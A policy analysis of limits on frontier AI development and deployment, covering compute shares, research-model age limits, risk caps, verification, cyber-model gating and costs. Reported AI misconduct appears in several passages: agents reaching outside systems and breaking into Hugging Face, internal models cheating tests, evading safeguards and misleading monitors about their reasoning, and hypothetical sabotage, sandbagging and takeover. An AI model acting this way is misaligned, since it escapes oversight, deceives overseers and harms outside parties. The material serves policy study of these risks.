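Under the pause, companies would temporarily stop making frontier models more capable, including models they had not released. The government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference for outside customers. Chips not serving these customers would sit idle. This is a development limit because customers would keep the existing models, but companies could not train better ones.

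The group sees the pause as a stopgap, partly because companies could keep making progress during it. They might stockpile training data, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. When the pause ended, companies would quickly make up some of the lost time.

The minimum shares would let some training continue. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. For Larch, that means at least 70,000 chips for customers, at least 25,000 for open safety research and at most 5,000 for everything that makes its models more capable, including training, experiments and running AI researchers. This is mainly a development limit, but it also limits internal deployment, because AI researchers have to share the 5,000 chips with all the other work on capabilities.

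Requiring publication means the regulator doesn't have to judge what counts as safety research. The group expects most research to mix safety with capability, and a company could always describe its work as safety research. If it must publish the code and results, it pays the full cost of any capability research it does on those chips, and its competitors get the benefit.

However, a company that has to publish its safety experiments may keep its best code out of them to avoid leaking it, and the experiments then reveal less about its real systems. The group would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. Even then, the group assumes the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power.

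A developer could meet the customer share and still use its customers' activity to train its own models. An outside firm might use Larch's model to produce training data and sell the data back, or Larch might train on its records of real customers' conversations. The group would forbid both. Because the research limit is a percentage, Larch could also buy another 100,000 chips and double its research allowance to 10,000 without breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling on research chips would prevent this, but the government would have to choose the number and justify it as the technology changed.

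### An age limit on the models that do research

An age limit would let a developer train any model but make it wait before using that model to build the next one. This is a deployment limit that applies to the developer's own staff.

The AI Futures Project suggests that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should conduct or assist AI research. This would delay any chance for a model with hidden aims to sabotage research or shape its successor. The public would also often get a model before the company's researchers could use it for AI research, whereas today the researchers usually get it first.

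In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation with a similar rule. He wants the legislation to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. He suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend that wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

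Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A 14-day wait delays Larch's research by less than 14 days, because the staff keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes the research s times as fast as the previous one did. In a wait of w days, the staff do work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so they lose w(1 − 1/s) days. If s is 1.5, they lose about 5 days in a 14-day wait and 30 days in a 90-day wait. If s is 3, they lose about 9 and 60 days.

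A nine-month wait could last longer than the whole project. If Larch needs 120 days to build the next model with the new model's help, it would need 180 days with the old model's help, so it would finish before the new model became available for research.

The delay therefore grows with the amount of help AI gives. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should expect the rule to cause little delay.

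Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system Anthropic can no longer stop, so the waits would add up to 84 days. That assumes no progress during the waits, which he grants is generous to Amodei. If each model were 1.5 times as fast as the last, the total would be only 28 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally, and faults Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on a guarantee that competitors will adopt it too.

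Competition is the main reason for that reluctance. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead. A law that binds all of them removes the concern about losing ground to American competitors.

A developer has several ways to satisfy an age limit without slowing much:

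- It can spend the wait on safety tests and preparations for release that it would have done anyway.
- It can describe capability research as safety work if safety work is exempt.
- It can bring out a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.
- It can describe the model's work on training software as ordinary programming.

The AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to cheat. But without an exemption, a company could not use its best model to study that model's dangers during the wait.

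### Limits on risk or on the speed of progress

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run option limits danger directly. Several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that the company causes a catastrophe over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

The group derives the 1% from an illustration. It supposes that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk a month for 18 months, their combined risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

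However, a slower transition needs a stricter monthly limit. If the same step took 30 months, a 1% limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit just under 0.6%. The group calls the 1% "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk cap rewards a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. It can act as a development limit if the company postpones training, or as a deployment limit if the company withdraws a suspect model from its own research. A company with strong evidence of safety could continue at full speed, which the group considers a benefit. But a company could avoid slowing by persuading the assessors that its models are safer than they are. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company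 it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. A minimum share of computing power is harder to abuse in this way because it is the same for everyone.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that companies write a limit on development speed into their own safety policies. Each company would estimate how fast it could improve its models while its safety procedures still worked, and commit not to go faster.

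Forethought, a research organisation, measures software progress by how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. It regards AI that could triple the 2020–23 pace as very dangerous. If a company used to halve its training requirements every 12 months, tripling the pace would mean halving them every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. Waiting for a tripling would leave little time to react, so under its proposal companies would pause once the pace had doubled and AI was plausibly the cause, unless they had strong protections.

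A company may exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", and it may adopt a new policy with a higher limit. Most companies in a close race could probably name a rival they considered less careful, so the commitment would be weak without an outside body to judge the claim. Forethought does want an independent third party to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. It describes its note as rough and ranks the speed limit below security, alignment, monitoring and outside oversight.

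The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes an if-then rule. Experts would specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer or strengthening defences against cyberattacks and epidemics. This would mainly be a development limit, though a softer one than a ban.

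The institute gives no thresholds and does not argue that today's automation justifies applying them. It wants CAISI to draft guidelines in advance. Fist and Khan, two of the institute's researchers, argue in a shorter version that concrete thresholds could help the two camps agree. Someone who thinks AI research will never reach a threshold loses little by accepting it.

A company could follow this rule and still speed up its AI development. The institute says that paced research might bring much faster improvements than today's, and some of the safety work the rule would encourage is meant to let automated research continue. The rule would redirect the most dangerous work but would not necessarily slow AI development as a whole.

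Amodei also wants the law to directly control how fast capabilities advance. According to Diario TI, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. An agency would block the training (a development limit) or use (a deployment limit) of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds would be set, so nobody can yet tell whether they would slow anyone. A company might also deliberately train a model to do badly on the capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

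Anthropic's earlier draft bill was narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report from October that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. That procedure would apparently have sent June's dispute over Fable 5 to court. But a danger that builds up slowly through automated research might never count as imminent, so the draft could not replace a waiting period.

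Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The draft would also override some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Amodei's November proposals drew opposition both from people who wanted stricter limits and from people who distrusted regulation. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that the plan relies on a regulator nobody has made trustworthy, and that large companies would write the rules to keep others out. Commerce's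 action in June, taken without published criteria, supports the first objection. The second is weaker because the rules would apply only to frontier developers, not to smaller companies.

### Who could check

The rules differ greatly in how much an inspector would have to judge.

| Rule | Kind of limit | What it counts | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token quota | Deployment | Tokens used by each user, organisation or service | Auditors with the host's billing records |
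| Pause or minimum shares (AI Futures Project) | Development | Share of computing power for each purpose | Auditors inside the company |
| Age limit (AI Futures Project, Amodei) | Deployment, for the developer's staff | Time since training ended | Auditors who can see what staff use the model for |
| Risk cap (AI Futures Project) | Either | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Several independent assessors |
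| Speed limit (Forethought) | Development | Software progress | The company, with outside approval of major decisions |
| If-then rule (Institute for Progress) | Mainly development | Risky research activities, with thresholds still to be set | A government body such as CAISI |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | Either | Capability compared with safety | An agency or licensed testers |

The AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the shares of computing power, though it would prefer auditors with employee-level access. To enforce an age limit, auditors would also have to read enough of a model's activity to tell AI research from other work. Billing records would not be enough, because they show how many tokens were used but not what they were used for.

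Congress could make checking easier before it limits anything. According to the Institute for Progress, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on certain internal models, including any model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. Both requirements would give regulators evidence that now stays inside the companies, though neither would limit use.

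The institute considers domestic enforcement possible today through the threat of legal action. An agreement between countries would need stronger proof, because neither side could send its police into the other's data centres. The institute lists four possible tools:

- meters that infer from power use and similar signals what kind of work a data centre is doing;
- secure features in chips that confirm how someone is using them;
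- spot checks that rerun a small sample of the work and compare the results;
- a trusted AI system that inspects confidential records, reports only whether the other side has kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

None of these is mature. By some optimistic measures, the institute says, barely 50 people worldwide work on the problem.

Without an agreement, American rules could hold for about a year at most before China caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy.

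The Institute for Progress wants to lengthen the American lead in AI, partly through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. A reader of Fist and Khan objected that extending the lead could accelerate the research they want to pace. Chip controls and security would not do this, since they slow rivals without speeding up American companies. The institute's proposals for more electricity and data centres could, unless the new capacity goes to customers and safety research.

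Amodei had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing capability gains so that safety work could keep up. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that essay combined controls on China with a proposed deal that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The deal would depend on the least developed verification tools, because each government would need to know how the other country's companies were using unreleased models.

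## Which kind of limit reduces which danger?

Deployment limits and capability restrictions work best against misuse by customers and much less well against dangers that start inside the company. In the table, "deployment limit" means a limit on outside users, such as a gate or a suspension.

| Danger | What a deployment limit does | What a capability restriction does | What neither touches |
|---|---|---|---|
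| Misuse by outside users | Keeps out unapproved people | Blocks dangerous tasks, unless someone finds a jailbreak | Open-weight models of similar ability |
| Theft of the weights | Very little | Helps only if the ability is missing from the weights | Security of servers and staff |
| Copying through outputs | Reduces the number of answers a rival can collect | Withholds the most dangerous answers | A rival's own research |
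| Harmful actions by the developer's own agents | Nothing | Nothing, if the developer tests without safeguards | Containment and monitoring of tests |
| Development that outruns oversight | Nothing directly | May slow other developers | The pace of the developer's own research |

### Misuse by outside users

Suppose a criminal wants to use Larch's newest model to break into a hospital's network. If Larch serves only approved organisations, the criminal has to fool the vetting or take over an approved account. Larch doesn't have to foresee what he will ask for, but once he is in, he has the full model. If Larch instead sells to everyone and screens requests with a classifier, the criminal can open an account in minutes but has to get each dangerous step past the classifier.

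He can also avoid Larch by downloading an open-weight model. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warned in July that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards. Some open models have few safeguards anyway. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without objecting, The Decoder reported. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed only three, but Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

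### How much time a gate can buy

A gate on Larch's model protects the hospital only until an open-weight model of similar ability appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how long that takes. In its tests, two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

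The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

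Newer results cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners four months earlier (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference between the two scores is small enough that chance could easily explain it.

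The index is probably the better guide, because ExploitBench tests only one kind of skill and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Memory may also have raised the ExploitBench scores, because the benchmark uses flaws in open-source code. When Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in open-source code, code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Both newer results still fall within AISI's range.

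The 30-day review window uses up part of this lag. Suppose Larch finishes a model on 1 March, and an open-weight equivalent will appear between 1 July and 1 October. If Larch's partners get the model at once, they have four to seven months to prepare. If only government testers have it for the first 30 days, the partners lose between a seventh and a quarter of that time. The loss could still be worthwhile if the testers find a serious fault. It would be smaller if open-weight developers learn from Larch's public models, because a later release would delay them too.

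An access limit that admits approved defenders makes better use of the months before freely available models catch up than one that shuts them out. Defenders lose the advantage from any one model once freely available models match it, but each new closed model gives them another. A standing system of such limits could therefore keep approved defenders a few months ahead of freely available tools for as long as closed models stay in the lead.

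A gate also gives the developer time to build safeguards. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 with its new classifiers in place.

### What defenders did with early access

Under Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

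Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected outsiders to take its results on trust.

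Anthropic had a reasonable answer in May, since it normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. That answer was weaker by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November, Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings, and its public ledger listed 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these, about 4% of the confirmed flaws and 0.6% of all findings. Only 15 of the fixes had come since September.

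The count misses some repairs, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. But the main problem is that people have to check what the model finds. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

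Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase, but it isn't clear how much came from gated models. Claude Security, which then used the publicly available Opus 4.7, helped companies patch over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Wide access to a weaker model thus produced far more repairs than Anthropic's open-source scan with the stronger one. Anthropic attributes this to the companies mostly fixing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers.

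Users also have to install a patch before it protects them. In mid-October, developers fixed a Linux flaw that an attacker could trigger remotely without logging in. Hackaday reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable at the end of the month. With delays like these, four months is a short lead, and a 90-day disclosure period alone would take up three-quarters of it.

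A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still a danger, because an attacker could find it too. The developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to other computers, have seen several cases in which an AI tool identified a flaw and another researcher later found it independently.

Defenders may not need to fix everything, though. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received an official number in 2026, only about 200 had appeared by mid-November on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. But it is hard to tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. The early access still gave large software companies a useful head start, but open-source projects needed more people to check and repair flaws before they could benefit much.

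### Theft of the weights

Thorough filtering of the training data is the only capability restriction that would reliably make Larch less dangerous in the hands of someone who stole its weights. Refusal training would offer little protection, because people who have the weights can often reverse it easily, as AISI notes about published models.

A gate could slightly reduce the risk of theft if it keeps the weights off other companies' cloud servers, because thieves would have fewer places to steal them from. It could also make theft more tempting, since a thief would get a model he couldn't otherwise use. Better server security and closer checks on the staff who can reach the weights would protect Larch much more.

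A thief gains less from stealing a model if an open-weight equivalent soon follows. Someone who steals a model on its release day gets its hacking abilities four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent is likely to appear. An unreleased model is worth more to a thief because the wait for an equivalent is longer.

### Copying through outputs

To copy a model by distillation, a rival needs a great many of its answers. Ten billion tokens of them would cost $500,000 at Fable 5's launch price. If Larch allows each account five million tokens a day, the rival could collect that many with 100 accounts in 20 days, so the cap would delay a well-funded rival by only a few weeks. A gate would be a greater obstacle, because the rival would need the help of approved customers, and Larch would probably notice if a hospital suddenly asked for billions of tokens.

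A capability restriction withholds particular answers. A rival can't train its model on exploits that Larch's model never wrote. But the rival's model can still learn a lot from ordinary programming answers, because hacking requires much of the same skill.

Rivals can also make progress without copying the gated model. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so outsiders would have had trouble collecting its answers, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on ExploitBench four months later. Z.ai may have learned from other companies' public models or relied on its own research. In either case, limiting access to Mythos Preview didn't prevent the result.

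### Harmful actions by a developer's own agents

In the summer of 2026, agents at several AI companies reached real systems outside those companies during internal tests or training. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated.

These incidents didn't involve customers, so limiting customers' access would not have prevented them. The June export order did cover some of Anthropic's staff, but only based on their nationality, so an American engineer could still have run the same tests.

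Classifiers wouldn't have helped much either, because a developer that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability has to test it without them. A restriction in the weights might have made the agents less able to attack, but the developer would then have been testing a weaker model.

Containment deals with this danger more directly. Larch could run its hacking tests on computers with no outside connection, have a separate system watch the agents, and stop a test at the first unexpected action. A government could require these precautions for internal deployment, which would be a deployment limit on the developer itself.

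### Development that outruns oversight

Limits on outside access also leave a gap between the models a company sells and the ones it uses itself. In October, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Hackaday reported that the model produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 each. The work was defensive, and OpenAI is working with the kernel's developers to fix the flaws. But outsiders can't judge how dangerous such a model is until the company tells them about it.

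In November, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, about safety concerns among employees at both companies. The concerns included that training by reward teaches models to cheat on tests and get round safeguards, and that the most advanced internal models gave misleading explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought they could solve the problems.

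In Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, a researcher warned that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, testing a model before release would become less reliable when it mattered most. Released models may already be getting harder to monitor. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring.

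The sources are anonymous, and their number is little evidence of how common these views are among thousands of employees. But neither company dismissed the concern in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

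Anthropic's reply identifies the main weakness of a gate against this danger, which is that it can widen the gap between a developer's internal and public models. If the government delays Larch's new model by three months while Larch's engineers use it to build the next one, customers are safer for those three months, but outside researchers have less time to study the model before its successor arrives. A restriction like the one on Fable 5's help with AI research doesn't close the gap, because the developer's own staff can use the full model. A limit on the age of the models that do research, or on the computing power for that research, would apply inside the company.

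### The costs of each kind of limit

The main drawback of a capability restriction is that it blocks some harmless requests. Better classifiers and trusted-access programmes reduce this problem, but a student or an independent security tester may have no credentials and will keep getting the weaker model's answers.

Deployment limits can exclude foreign users. A company in Toronto that builds its product on an American hosted model depends on decisions in Washington, and in June it had no warning of the cutoff. An open-weight model avoids that risk because, as AISI points out, a company can run it privately and the provider can't change or withdraw it later. Open models also tend to cost less. One of AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. Switching would mean accepting a somewhat weaker model. In May, Epoch AI estimated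 that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. American limits on foreign access could therefore push customers towards Chinese models.

Supporters of these limits can reply that the government could exempt allied countries and restrict only the models with the most dangerous abilities. Before the June order, Anthropic had begun extending access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline. The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries, so it was a poor example of the drawbacks of a more careful limit. But even a careful limit would deny an adversary the model's abilities for only a few months, which makes a worldwide ban hard to justify.

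Excluded defenders also lose a tool for protecting themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too little time for a hospital to adapt.

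The Glasswing results partly support the critic. Defenders in the programme already had more findings than they could check, so giving the model to more people would have added to the backlog unless those people could also make repairs. But the results also strengthen the case for admitting companies that can fix their own code. Anthropic has offered some help to those outside the programme by releasing its flaw-finding tools on request to trusted security teams, who can use them with its public models.

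The usual reply to worries about favouritism is that a few organisations maintain software that everyone else relies on, so helping them first protects the most people. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first partners on this basis. It is a good reason to include a company that maintains an operating system, but a weaker reason to include one bank and leave out another, since each bank mostly protects its own customers. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the government published its criteria and let rejected companies appeal.

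## How can a limit on access slow a developer down?

A limit on access slows a developer if it takes away something the developer needs to build its next model, such as staff time, money, computing power or use of its current model. It can also speed the developer up, because the developer can run experiments on chips it no longer needs for serving customers.

| What changes | Effect on progress | When it begins | Which limits cause it |
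|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose the newest model | Slower | At once | A suspension or gate that covers staff |
| Engineers and chips move to safeguards and government tests | Slower | At once, or before release | A review, or an order that the developer has to negotiate away |
| Customers pay less | Slower | After months | Any limit on customers |
| Users send less feedback | Slower | Within weeks | A suspension or a delayed release |
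| The release waits for a review | Later release, little change to research | At once | A review window or a gate |
| Customers' chips become free | Faster | Within days or weeks | Any limit that reduces use |

### Staff lose the newest model

Developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a mid-2025 workshop with researchers from AI companies, government and universities. At the time, AI helped most with engineering, such as writing code and fixing bugs, and less with choosing and interpreting experiments. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

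AI now does much more of the engineering. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Losing access to the newest model therefore probably slows an engineer more than it slows a colleague who decides which experiments to run.

The June order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from Mythos 5 for 14 days, but the number of people affected isn't public. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a July 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An order like June's would affect a smaller share, because the 70% includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

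Export licences would not have restored access quickly. Each application covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work while the Commerce Department reviews the application. A two-week order could easily end before the department made its first decision.

A permanent rule would have a larger effect because it would also influence hiring. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Researchers who expected such a rule might work in another country, and the American developer would lose their ideas as well as the help they got from the model.

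### How much output the company loses

AI speeds up only part of a research cycle, so the length of the whole cycle is:

time = (work AI speeds up ÷ speed-up) + the rest

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process which don't speed up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck.

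Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research cycle at Larch takes 10 days without AI, and that AI speeds up 6 days of the work but not the other 4. The newest model does its part four times as fast as a person, so the cycle takes 6 ÷ 4 + 4 = 5.5 days. With the previous model, which is three times as fast as a person, the cycle takes 6 ÷ 3 + 4 = 6 days.

Someone who has to go back to the previous model completes 5.5 cycles for every 6 they completed before, a loss of 8.3%. If a government order covers 40% of the staff and everyone contributes equally, Larch loses 3.3% of its output, or about half a day of work over two weeks.

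The example assumes that the newest model makes Larch 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI (10 ÷ 5.5), which is near the top of the published estimates. Anthropic's researchers said in the spring that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, let them produce about four times as much. But according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would make its overall progress less than twice as fast.

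Todd doubts the fourfold figure. He cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the real gain in staff productivity at around 1.6 times. Todd calculates that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. On that estimate, an affected researcher who lost AI altogether would lose about 17% of their progress (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), and one who lost only the newest model would lose less.

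The loss grows quickly under other assumptions. Each row below keeps the 10-day cycle and the order that covers 40% of staff.

| Days of work AI speeds up | Newest model | Model that staff fall back on | Loss per affected person | Loss for the company | Time lost in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4x | 3x | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0.5 days |
| 6 | 4x | None | 45% | 18% | 2.5 days |
| 9 | 4x | 3x | 18.8% | 7.5% | 1.1 days |
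| 9 | 10x | 3x | 52.5% | 21% | 2.9 days |
| 9 | 4x | None | 67.5% | 27% | 3.8 days |

A limit on access slows a developer much less if its staff can fall back on an older model, as Anthropic's foreign staff could with Opus 4.8 in June. An order that covered every model above some level of ability, including the older ones, would slow development far more in the same two weeks. An order would also have a far larger effect if it came after AI had taken over most of the cycle, or just after an unusually large improvement.

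The company's loss also depends on how people work together. If an American engineer has to wait for code from a French colleague, the colleague's delay holds them both up. If the American can take over the tasks that need the newest model, the company loses less than the average suggests.

### Staff and computing power move to other work

Staff who work on safeguards or government tests have less time to work on the next model. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, though it didn't publish how many there were. The government had not yet restricted the model, so these moves resulted from the capability restriction that Anthropic had chosen, not from the June order.

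The order also led Anthropic to work on another classifier and to promise staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this would have happened anyway, since Anthropic had been working with several government departments on the 2 June executive order for weeks before the suspension.

How much a developer slows down depends on which staff it moves to safeguards work. Suppose Larch has 1,000 technical staff and doubles its safeguards team from 50 to 100, taking 5% of its technical staff off other work. If the 50 who move are junior programmers, AI may be able to do much of their previous work. If they are experienced engineers who also review everyone else's code, their colleagues wait longer for reviews.

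In the 10-day example, the reviews fall within the 4 days that AI doesn't speed up. If those 4 days become 4.4, a cycle with the newest model takes 5.9 days instead of 5.5, and output falls by 6.8%. That is about twice the 3.3% Larch loses when 40% of its staff go back to the previous model. So a government could slow a developer more by asking for its best engineers for a month than by barring a large part of its staff from the newest model.

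Lending chips to a government for testing slows a developer down in a similar way, because research uses many more chips than the final training of a model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

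Preparing for a future order takes staff time too. Just Security recommends that developers adopt technology control plans, which defence contractors already use to decide which employees may see controlled information. A developer would vet staff in sensitive roles and log their prompts to internal models and the models' responses. This takes some time every year, but it could keep a later order from shutting out most of the foreign staff.

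### Customers send less money and less feedback

Revenue pays for the chips that train and run a developer's next models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress continues to depend on more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow revenue growth and therefore the growth of computing power.

A short suspension does little to slow a developer through lost revenue. The chips the developer already has keep working, and most of its budget comes from investors, not customers. Suppose the developer Larch earns $100 million a day, including $30 million from its newest model. The government suspends that model for 19 days, and customers move two-thirds of their spending on it to an older Larch model. Larch loses $10 million a day, or $190 million over the suspension, which is about 0.5% of its annual revenue.

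Investors could react more strongly than customers, because someone deciding whether to finance a new data centre cares about revenue over several years. If the suspension leads investors to expect more suspensions, Larch could find it harder to raise money long after the model returns. The lack of funding would take months or years to slow research, since a data centre financed today would not open for some time.

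Customers also show a developer where its model fails. Anthropic values this enough to keep storing Fable 5 traffic, even though it says the policy hurts its relations with customers. A suspension stops new examples of failures from coming in, while a gate makes them fewer and less varied, because a group of power companies will not use a model in the same ways as the general public.

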